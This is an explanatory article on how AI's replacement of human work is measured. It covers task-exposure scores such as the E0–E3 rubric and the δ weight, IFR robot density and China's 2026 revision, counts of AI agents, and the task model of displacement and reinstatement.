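# Units for measuring how much work AI replaces

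## What it means to say AI has replaced work

Researchers, companies and governments measure how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) now does in several ways. Some count machines, such as the industrial robots in a country's factories. Others rate whether AI could speed up the tasks in an occupation, measure the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, use a company's computing power to estimate how many workers its AI amounts to, or look at sales and payrolls. Each method has its own unit, and there is no fixed rate for converting one unit into another.

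A search in 2026 for a single figure on how much work AI has replaced would have turned up four that seem to clash. Clerical and office jobs rank high on scores of exposure to AI, according to a review from Brookings, a US policy institute. The International Federation of Robotics publishes the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which does not count AI software. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that a company like OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers". The Yale Budget Lab found no connection in October 2026 between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

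All four can be true at once. An office can have a lot of work that AI could do, yet hardly use AI and employ as many people as before. To see how, we need to be careful about what "work" means.

### Jobs, tasks and hours

A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A task is a piece of work with a recognizable result, such as an answer to a customer's complaint. An hour of work is time that someone spends on tasks. AI takes over tasks, or parts of them, and the job often continues in a changed form. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that bank tellers, for instance, moved from handling cash to serving customers.

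The result depends heavily on which of the three is counted. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks are exposed to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The exposed share of all work could be far below 80%, because a worker with 10% of their tasks exposed has 90% that are not. That 10% might take one hour of the week or fifteen, since a list of tasks does not include how long each one takes. The same paper describes an older estimate, from before chatbots, by the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. When they accounted for the different tasks within each occupation, the estimated share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to between 9% and 14% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

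Augmentation means AI helps a person who still does the task. For example, AI might draft replies to customers' emails, which a clerk then corrects and sends. Substitution means AI does work that the firm would otherwise have paid a person to do, such as reading and answering those emails without anyone's involvement.

The distinction between replacing a worker and assisting one blurs when work is measured in hours. If a reply used to take a clerk twelve minutes and now takes seven, the clerk still does the task, but it needs five fewer minutes of human work. With enough emails, the firm can manage with fewer clerks. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which rates tasks country by country, accounts for this by giving a task an "augmentation path" only if the technology cuts the human labor in a meaningful share of it, "even if a human remains central overall".

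Whether AI automates tasks or augments the people doing them still seems to matter for who gets hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations, based on US payroll records through September 2025. The fall came mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks.

Substitution can also happen without anyone at the firm thinking of it that way. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 employed adults said that AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. A contractor who lost such a task has probably lost some paid hours, but a coworker may just have filled the time with something else.

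### From what AI can do to how many people work

Before AI can reduce employment, it has to be able to do a task and someone has to use it for that task. The gross hours replaced are the hours people would have spent on the work AI now does, before counting any new work it creates. New demand, checking AI's work and new tasks add back some hours, and the net employment change is the difference, measured in paid hours or jobs.

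Exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job AI could do, explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who actually uses AI, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's short account of the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. Part of the reason is that firms consider more than capability. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the choice between a person and an AI for a given task as a matter of cost and risk, so a firm may not use a capable system where a mistake would be expensive.

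AI use does not convert neatly into hours of work replaced either. The quarterly US survey behind a chart on the FRED Blog separately measures the share of workers who used AI at work last week, the share of work hours in which AI assisted, and the share of hours it saved. All three are rising, but only the last is close to gross hours replaced. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) uses a well-designed question about time saved, which asked recent AI users how many additional hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, and 31% said one to two. These answers slightly understate gross hours replaced, because respondents will already have subtracted the time they spent prompting and correcting the AI.

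The units in use measure different steps in this chain. Time horizons, which state the length of task an AI can complete, and success rates on paid projects both measure capability. Exposure scores predict capability task by task. Records of AI use and AI companies' revenue measure the second step, as robot density does for robots. Worker equivalents calculated from computing power are hard to place because they estimate how much AI work the hardware could run, regardless of demand. Payroll and employment statistics measure the last step, but they also reflect everything else that happens in the economy. Most people mean the gross hours when they ask how much work AI has replaced, but there is hardly any direct data on those hours beyond surveys of time saved.

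### Why gross and net can have opposite signs

Suppose ten clerks work a total of 400 hours a week, and AI takes over emails that used to fill 120 of them. The gross figure is 120 hours replaced. Checking and repairing the AI's answers now takes 25 hours, and maintaining the help pages it draws on, which is a new task, takes 15. Cheaper support also lets the firm open an evening phone line, which needs 50 hours. The net loss is therefore 30 hours a week, less than one full-time job. If the evening line proves popular and needs 100 hours, the gross figure is still 120, but the office ends up with 20 more hours of work a week than it started with.

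Economists have a general version of this story called the task model. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) start from the idea that making anything, such as a shirt, takes many tasks, from design and weaving to accounting and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. Automation means that capital becomes able to do a task that previously needed a person.

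This has two effects on the demand for labor. The direct one is the displacement effect, in which people lose the task and a smaller share of the value the firm produces goes to wages. The other is the productivity effect, in which the task costs less, so the firm can produce and sell more, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that are not automated. Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting gain the reinstatement effect. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary of their work, gives the example of internet search, which probably reduced the need for corporate librarians and created jobs for web page designers and search engine optimizers.

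The mathematics is short. Line up the tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. The tasks in use fill a stretch of length one that ends at a point *N*, and machines do everything up to a point *I*. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of the value produced is *N* − *I*. Automation raises *I* and so lowers the share; new tasks raise *N* and so raise it. What employers pay out in total is then:

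Wage bill = value added × labor share

Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value added and pays 60% of it, $60 million, in wages. Automation then cuts the labor share to 50%. If the savings are large and value added grows to $130 million, the wage bill rises to $65 million. If value added grows to only $105 million, the wage bill falls to $52.5 million. The wage bill stays at $60 million if value added grows to $120 million.

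Mediocre automation is worse for workers than brilliant automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that is good enough to replace a person but not enough better or cheaper to make the business grow. Their example is automated customer service. Two AI systems could therefore replace the same gross hours of work but leave very different numbers of people employed, and a count of replaced hours would not show the difference.

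In American farming, horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced so much manual labor that labor's share of the value produced fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Agriculture was then a third of the economy. Yet total demand for labor rose, because activity moved toward industry, which was far more labor-intensive, and because new factory and clerical work raised labor's share within industry from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

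Small net changes can also hide large gross ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered US labor demand by about 0.48% a year while reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the net change reflects almost none of the automation in those four decades. From 1987 to 2017, they estimate, displacement lowered labor demand by 0.7% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35%, which reduced it by about 10% over the thirty years.

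Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these rates from changes in each industry's labor share, not from counts of tasks. They removed the part of each change that wages and capital costs could explain, then treated a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. When an industry had both within the same five years, the method captures only the difference, so the estimates are lower bounds.

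The model predicts the wage bill, but not how a fall in it divides between fewer jobs and lower pay. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found both among new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects. Employment was at first 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. A count of jobs alone would miss much of this effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the basic model compares the economy before and after a change and assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into other work, when many spend time unemployed.

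"Displacement" means different things in different papers. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) defines it as the net fall in labor demand once all the effects have combined. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses it for tasks that move to capital, in a model where the workforce is fixed and headcount cannot fall. The terms "gross hours replaced" and "net employment change" are clumsier but harder to confuse.

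### Four tests for any unit

A unit often counts something narrower than its name suggests. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6% said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI. Both figures reflect workers' own beliefs about why they lost or found a job, and the first leaves out graduates whom nobody hired, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net gain in jobs.

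A measure also needs a conversion rate, an assumption about how much human work each counted unit equals. For robots, dollars and tokens (the chunks of text that AI models read and write, and by which their use is billed), somebody has to decide how many hours of labor each one equals. Even a unit that already comes in hours needs a conversion rate. OpenAI reported that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of its own daily users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents at once. Those hours measure how long the agents ran. In one hour, an agent might do what takes a person a full day, or it might produce work that has to be thrown away.

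A third test is whether the number can be added across firms and years. A firm that uses AI to win customers from its rivals may hire people while the rivals let people go, so its own payroll is a poor guide to employment in the whole industry. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models another link between firms, in which workers who lose their jobs spend less and every firm's revenue falls, including that of firms that automated nothing. Adding across years can count the same work twice. If AI answers 120 hours' worth of emails a week in 2025 and still does so in 2026, it has replaced 120 hours a week, not 240.

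The last test of a replacement figure is whether it is compared with the work that people would have done without AI. If a company uses AI to translate an old archive that it would never have paid a translator to work on, it has replaced no one, however many hours a translator would have needed. For a whole country, the choice of comparison is a matter of judgment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, and about 700,000 fewer than in April 2023. The researchers who produced the figures say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates with older graduates and young workers without degrees,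 and finds no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026.

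## Robot density and counts of AI agents

Robots are the easiest kind of automation to count, because each one is a physical machine that a company sold to a customer. The standard unit is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes it for more than 40 countries, and newspapers and policy reports use it to rank those countries by how automated they are.

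South Korea had 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, or about one for every nine employees. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, which reports the newest data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), lists 873 for Singapore, 469 for Germany, 323 for the United States and 193 for China. The average was 152 worldwide, 214 in North America and 144 in Asia. Many articles still quote the IFR's 2024 figures, which were 1,220 for South Korea, 267 for Western Europe, 204 for North America and 131 for Asia.

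The IFR divides the number of robots by the number of employees to compare big countries with small ones, just as economists divide a country's income by its population. In its words, the number of employees "serves as a measure of economic size". The calculation doesn't measure how many people's work a robot does, so a density of 1,066 doesn't mean that robots have replaced 1,066 of every 10,000 workers. The IFR does encourage a broader reading, though. In its *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), its president at the time called density a "barometer" of automation.

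### How the IFR counts a robot

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) defines an industrial robot, for the IFR's statistics, as a machine, usually a mechanical arm, that moves along or around at least three axes and follows a program without a person at the controls. People must also be able to give it new tasks by changing the program and adapt it to different uses by changing its hardware.

Robot density leaves out a lot of automation. Conveyor belts and looms do not count, because nobody can reprogram them for other work. Automated storage and retrieval systems do not count either, nor do machines built only to put components on circuit boards. A warehouse could therefore replace most of its staff with automated cranes without adding to the country's robot density. A robot arm that mixes drinks in a bar does count as an industrial robot, because it has the mechanics of a factory robot.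 If a wheeled platform carries an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, which it reports separately.

No one counts the robots in use in factories. Suppliers report how many they installed in each country, and the IFR also accepts figures for shipments. A robot that sits in a storeroom for a year may therefore count as installed, and one that a reseller exports without reporting it counts in the wrong country. For every country except Japan, whose robot association reports its own total, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations and treats the sum as the number of robots in operation. This assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years.

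The IFR's estimates of robot density depend heavily on its assumption that robots last 12 years. Under this assumption, a country that installs 30,000 robots a year, about as many as South Korea does, has 360,000 in operation. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be closer to the truth, which would raise the count to 450,000 and the density by 25%. Müller expects cheap robots to last less than five years, which would lower the count. The IFR keeps the 12-year rule because it considers a full survey of working robots infeasible.

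The IFR takes the number of employees from several sources, including the OECD, the International Labour Organization and national statistics offices, according to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026). These figures arrive late, so recent robot densities often use preliminary or estimated employment.

### How China fell from third place to 22nd

In 2024 the IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, despite what the IFR's president called "a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people" (IFR, *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, 2024). The IFR first reported a density of 567 for 2024, but revised it to 166 in April 2026 after adopting updated Chinese employment data.

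| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023, published in 2024 | 2024, published in 2025 | 2024, revised in April 2026 | 2025, published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 470 | 567 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 177 | 132 | 152 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 449 | 469 |
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,066 |

The revision changed the number of workers and left the number of robots operating in China in 2024 at about 2.03 million. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, Michael had already worked out the problem from public data. Dividing the number of robots by the density gives the workforce that the IFR must have used, about 37 million for 2023. That is close to an official Chinese count of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category that dates from the command economy and omits private companies. China's 2023 economic census counted 105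 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed.

The same division gives China a manufacturing workforce of about 36 million at the old density of 567 and about 122 million at the new density of 166. The revision also accounts for the drop in the world average from 177 to 132. That drop implies about 90 million more manufacturing workers worldwide, nearly all of them the newly counted workers in China.

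Michael's estimate was 167, almost identical to the IFR's new figure, but the close match is partly luck, because the IFR used both more robots and more workers. Michael divided the number of robots in 2023 by 105 million employees. The IFR used the number of robots in 2024, and its figure implies a workforce of 122 million, which is about what you get by including the self-employed. Without them, China's density in 2024 would have been about 193. The comparison with the United States may be uneven, because the workforce implied by the US figure matches a count of payroll employees, which excludes the self-employed. Whether or not China's self-employed are counted, its density is well below the US figure of 307.

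The robot densities in different IFR press releases can't be compared directly. The IFR put Asia's density at 182 for 2023 and 131 for 2024, and described the latter as an 11% increase, which is correct only if the 2023 figure is recalculated with the new data. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who welcomed the correction but said it would force people to rethink how they see China as a robot power. China's lead in number of robots has not shrunk. It installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world's total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

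South Korea's figure may have had a similar, smaller correction. Its density fell by 13% between the 2024 and 2025 figures, although its factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025. With an unchanged workforce, that fall would require a net loss of about 49,000 robots. About 79,000 would therefore have had to reach the end of their 12-year service life at once, more than twice as many as South Korea has installed in a typical recent year. A larger count of workers is a more likely explanation, but the IFR gave no reason in its announcement.

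### When density rises because workers leave

Real changes in the workforce can distort robot density as much as statistical ones. A region with 1,000 robots and 50,000 manufacturing workers has a density of 200 robots per 10,000 workers. If a clothing factory with 10,000 workers and no robots moves abroad, 40,000 workers remain and the density rises to 250. The region looks 25% more automated, but no robot has taken over anyone's work.

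In China's old figures, robot density rose by 21% between 2023 and 2024, from 470 to 567 robots per 10,000 workers, but the number of robots rose by only about 15%. If the worker count had stayed the same, density would have reached about 540. The other 27 points, more than a quarter of the rise, came from a fall in the counted workforce from about 37.4 million to 35.8 million. Some of those workers may have moved to private firms, which the old count excluded.

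Aging has a similar effect. China's population fell by 1.39 million in 2024, and Zuo reports in the South China Morning Post that analysts think robots are helping to offset the decline in the workforce. If a factory buys a robot because it cannot find anyone to replace a retired welder, the robot has not taken work from anyone the factory would otherwise have employed. Robot density still rises, because the factory has one more robot and one fewer worker.

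Density can also stay flat while a factory automates. Suppose a factory with 200 robots and 1,000 workers buys 100 more robots, cuts its prices and wins so many orders that it hires 500 more people. It now has 50% more robots but the same density. To learn how robots affect employment, researchers need to compare places or industries that adopted them at different speeds.

### What robots did to jobs

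The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, the economists behind the task model. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. A booming local economy might lead firms both to hire and to buy robots, which would make a simple comparison of areas with many and few robots unreliable. They therefore measured each area's exposure to robots using its existing mix of industries and how fast each industry adopted robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States. By this measure, an area full of car plants was heavily exposed to robots whether or not its own economy was doing well.

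Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in employment by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in an exposed area, relative to other areas. Their national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because they allow for the benefits that cheaper goods bring to the rest of the country.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. If about 60% of people have a job, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, so each robot meant about 3.3 fewer people in work. This net figure includes jobs lost in local shops and services as well as jobs gained elsewhere, so it does not mean that a robot does the work of 3.3 people.

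The "per thousand workers" here also differs from the IFR's unit because it covers all workers, not just those in manufacturing. If manufacturing employs a tenth of the workforce, as it roughly did in the United States in 2007, one more robot per thousand workers raises the IFR's density by 100. Applying the 0.2 points to a rise of ten in the IFR's figure would overstate the effect tenfold.

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compares industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 by their growth in robots per hour worked. To separate the effect of robots from other causes, it uses the fact that some industries had more tasks suited to robots, such as welding. Graetz and Michaels found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and lowered prices. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, although the share of work going to low-skilled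 workers fell.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues estimated in *German Robots* (2017) that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, or about 275,000 in total. New service jobs made up for the whole loss. In a later version of the study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), they found that existing workers in affected factories were more likely to stay with their employer, often in new tasks. The loss fell mainly on young people, who found fewer factory jobs open to them.

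These studies differ more on robots' effects outside manufacturing than within it. Robots displaced manufacturing workers in both the United States and Germany, which the task model calls the displacement effect. Services grew enough to offset this loss in Germany but not in the exposed US areas, perhaps partly because laid-off workers there had less to spend locally. German unions and works councils, which represent employees within a firm, probably also made it easier to retrain workers than to dismiss them.

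Part of the difference comes from the method. Graetz and Michaels compared industries with one another. If robots in car factories cause nearby restaurants to close, their comparison does not attribute those job losses to the car industry. The US and German studies compared areas, so they include the restaurant losses but need further assumptions to estimate a national total from local effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model trade between areas, which makes their national figure of 0.2 points less certain than the local one.

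Comparing individual firms can give the opposite result from measuring the whole industry. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and employment across the industry fell.

There is therefore no fixed number of jobs lost per robot. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025. If we ignore the old robots they replaced, they would eliminate about 1.2 million jobs at the US rate of 3.3 jobs per robot. At the German rate, they would eliminate about 700,000 manufacturing jobs but cause no net job loss across the economy. Neither rate was estimated for China or for modern robots, so I would not trust either one.

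### Why an AI agent is harder to count than a robot

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. Some companies have begun to count agents as if they were staff. Bob Sternfels, who leads the consulting firm McKinsey, said in January 2026 that it had a workforce of 60,000, with 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. Soon afterwards, the firm put the number of agents at 25,000. BNY, a bank with about 50,000 employees, said in mid-2025 that it had only a few dozen "digital employees", which had their own logins and reported to human managers.

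McKinsey and BNY were counting different things, so McKinsey almost certainly did not have hundreds of times as much work done by AI as BNY. BNY's digital employees came in a few types, such as one that fixed weaknesses in code, and the bank could run several copies of each type, assigned to different teams. BNY could therefore have two digital employees or several dozen, depending on whether you count types or copies.

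Ratios of agents to people have the same problem. Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index proposed the "human-agent ratio" as something for managers to get right. In 2024 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, hoped the company would one day have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants, or 2,000 per employee. In 2026 he described a future with 75,000 employees and 7.5 million agents, or 100 per employee. The second ratio is twenty times lower, but AI could easily do more work in that future if each agent did much more.

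An accounts department of 30 people might use AI to process 1,200 invoices a day. The company has written one set of instructions, so it could report one agent. It could also report 40, the number of copies running at the busiest moment, or 1,200, because each invoice starts a fresh copy. If each copy hands parts of the job to three helpers, the company could report 3,600 helpers. Depending on what it counts, the department has anywhere from one agent for every 30 people to 120 agents per person. The number of invoices and the hours people would have needed to process them are the same in every case.

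A robot arm is in one place, works on one thing at a time and costs money to duplicate, so two arms can usually do about twice as much as one. Suppliers also have records of robot sales. Copying an AI agent, by contrast, costs almost nothing until the copy runs, and a company can split one agent into five, or merge five into one, by rewriting a few instructions. A better model can also make the same agent far more capable overnight.

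Older office automation did have a countable unit. Vendors of "robotic process automation", software that clicks through forms and copies data between programs, have often sold licenses that let each software robot run one process at a time. A company's count of these robots therefore showed at least how many processes it could run at once. A count of AI agents can still be useful, for example to a security team that needs to know how many agents have logins and what each can access, regardless of how much work they do.

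In 2026 Salesforce, which sells business software, tried to avoid the problems of counting agents by counting the tasks they complete. It calls each discrete task an "agentic work unit" and said it had delivered about 2.4 billion of them. This is better than counting agents, because copying an agent adds no units unless the copies complete more tasks. But a company can split one task into several as easily as it can split an agent, so looking up an order, checking the refund policy and issuing the refund could count as one unit or three.

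The unit also doesn't represent a set amount of working time. If each unit would have taken a person ten seconds, 2.4 billion units would equal about 3,300 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. At one minute each, they would equal 20,000 years, and at ten minutes, 200,000. To convert the units into gross hours replaced, Salesforce would have to time people on a sample of the same tasks and find out which of those tasks its customers would otherwise have paid someone to do.

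## Task-exposure scores

Exposure scores start from the tasks people do, so they don't require converting a count of robots or AI agents into an amount of human work. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation, judge which ones AI could do or speed up, and combine the judgments into one number per occupation. Most use the task list in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, which covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks.

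### From 47% of jobs to 9%

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) made task-exposure estimates famous by putting about 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They showed machine-learning experts the task descriptions of 70 occupations and asked which occupations computers could take over. They then trained a model to predict these answers from nine O\*NET measures of things that computers found hard, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They used the model to calculate a probability of automation for 702 occupations, which employed 97% of US workers. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

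This method gives everyone in an occupation the same risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn got their much lower estimate, 9%, from a survey in which individual workers reported what they do. A later OECD study also used data on individual workers and estimated 14%.

Both later studies took their judgments about what computers can do from Frey and Osborne's 70 occupations, so a disagreement about that does not explain the gap between 9% and 47%. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that the study with the 9% figure also included workers' sex, age, education and income in its model. A female taxi driver with a doctorate would then look safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven taxis for decades, although the cars would replace both of them. The OECD study left these traits out and still got 14%, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

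Much of the remaining gap between the two estimates probably comes from the 70% cutoff. The OECD study gave the median job a 48% chance of automation, so many jobs fell in the middle of the scale, below the cutoff. Frey and Osborne's model put most occupations close to 0% or 100%. A model that spreads the same judgments more evenly can cut the share of jobs above the cutoff by two-thirds.

### Scores from abilities and patents

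Later researchers stopped classifying whole occupations as either automatable or not. Felten and colleagues chose ten applications of AI that were improving quickly, such as image recognition and translation. They asked 2,000 people on a crowd-work website how each application related to 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension. An occupation scores high if it relies on the abilities that respondents linked to AI. The scores average zero by design, so they rank occupations but don't measure the share of tasks or workers affected.

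Webb measured exposure without asking for opinions. He extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and measured how often similar pairs occur in O\*NET's task descriptions. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) point out that developers are more likely to patent inventions that involve hardware, which biases the index by giving less weight to work that a general chatbot can do.

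### The rubric behind most current scores

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the scoring rules, or rubric, on which most researchers now rely. The team, mostly from OpenAI, asked whether access to a large language model would let a person finish a task in half the usual time or less, with an equally good result. "Equally good" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task goes into one of four classes:

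- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2, exposure with further software: a chatbot alone is not enough, but someone could build software around it that would halve the time, such as a program that searches a company's own records.
- E3, exposure with image tools: the task needs a system that can also handle images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this class with E2 in their results.

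"GPTs are GPTs" sets the threshold at a 50% reduction in the time a task takes because raters could apply that figure easily, and it calls the threshold "somewhat arbitrary". A task counts in full if AI cuts its time by 50%, but not at all if AI cuts it by 45%.

Eloundou and colleagues rated the plainly physical activities themselves, and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models rated most of the others. The contractors usually saw a general activity without knowing which job it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies to both casino cashiers and people who run online shops. Separately, an early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks in the database.

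The human raters and GPT-4 gave the same rating to about 66% of tasks. They agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone was enough, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so two raters who picked tasks at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. The two sets of scores are much closer when averaged over a whole occupation, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

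An occupation's score adds up its tasks:

Score = share of E1 tasks + δ × share of E2 and E3 tasks

The weight δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with further software. Eloundou and colleagues reported results for δ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and preferred 0.5 because the extra software takes investment. At δ = 0.5, they estimated that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, a widely quoted figure, and that 19% work in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed. The 19% falls to 3% at δ = 0 and rises to 49% at δ = 1.

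Suppose an insurance clerk spends 40% of the week writing letters (E1), 30% checking claims against company records (E2), 20% meeting customers in person (E0) and 10% updating the company's database (E2). The score depends on δ:

- δ = 0: 0.40 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.40
- δ = 0.5: 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60
- δ = 1: 0.40 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.80

A score of 0.60 does not mean that AI can replace 60% of the clerk's hours. In a 40-hour week, the letters take 16 hours, and halving that time saves 8 hours, or 20% of the week. If the company buys software that also halves the time spent on records and the database, the total saving is 16 hours, or 40% of the week. The true saving could be larger, since a task counts if AI at least halves the time it takes.

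This example weights each task by the time it takes. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on time, so they gave every task equal weight or counted "core" tasks twice. With equal weights, the clerk's score at δ = 0.5 would be 0.50. Weighting tasks without time data also gave barbers a score that the researchers admit is curiously high, probably because keeping the shop's accounts counted about as much as cutting hair.

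### Who counts as exposed when δ changes

Policy reports often convert scores into a headcount by counting everyone in occupations that score above 0.5. The clerk's occupation passes 0.5 when δ exceeds 0.25, which moves everyone in it from "not exposed" to "exposed" at once.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) measured how much such choices matter across the US workforce. Seven open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and rerun, rated all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in the current O\*NET. The new rubric kept the four classes but described a 2026 chatbot that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software, without special connections to a company's internal systems.

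Mouchel and colleagues produced four versions of the index by varying the prompt and the method of averaging. Each model rated every task once from its description alone and once with added context. The context consisted of news and research passages on what AI can do, survey data on working conditions in the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into steps and rate it by the steps that take up most of the time. The researchers then combined the seven models' ratings using either a plain average or a weighted average calibrated to Anthropic's records of the tasks people use Claude for.

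At δ = 0.5, the 2023 ratings by GPT-4 put 36.2 million US workers, or 28%, in occupations with a score above 0.5. Without the added context, the new ratings put 69.0 million workers in such occupations with a plain average and 49.9 million after calibration. With the context, those counts fell to 39.0 million and 30.1 million. The same models rated the same tasks each time, but the highest count is more than double the lowest.

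About 92% of tasks show no recorded use of Claude, so calibration lowers the count by giving the most weight to whichever model gives the lowest ratings. This reduction has little to do with what AI can do. Qwen3 got just over half of the total weight.

Changing δ has an even larger effect. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with a score above 0.5.

| δ | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings with context, plain average | 2026 ratings with context, calibrated |
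|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Someone could show that AI exposure had grown since 2023 by picking δ = 0, or that it had shrunk by picking δ = 1. The lines cross because the new models attributed much less exposure to software that nobody has built, putting only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 and E3 when they had the context, compared with GPT-4's 41%. Six of the seven also attributed more exposure to what a chatbot can do today, putting more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had.

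Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right value of δ. Two people could agree on all the facts about what AI can do now and what it could do with further software, and still disagree about how much the second should count as exposure today. The right value depends on what the index is for, so Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses one for policy publish results for several values of δ.

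They are right as long as the score has no date attached. But if a government wants to know how many tasks AI will be able to speed up by 2030, δ is a factual quantity, the share of E2 and E3 tasks for which the necessary software will exist by then. Researchers could estimate that share from how quickly such software has appeared so far. The new ratings give a rough hint. Of the tasks that GPT-4 put in E2 in 2023, the calibrated version with context moved 18% up to E1, left 41% in place and moved 41% down to E0. But the 18% is a poor estimate of δ, because it leaves out tasks for which companies now sell specialized software, which still count as E2, and because the raters and the rubric changed.

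The new index also changes which workers look exposed. The score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86 in the calibrated version with context, and the score for general pediatricians falls from 0.48 to 0.05. In the lowest-paid fifth of the workforce, the share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% to 0.5%, while in the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining program that used the new scores would therefore send more of its money to well-paid people.

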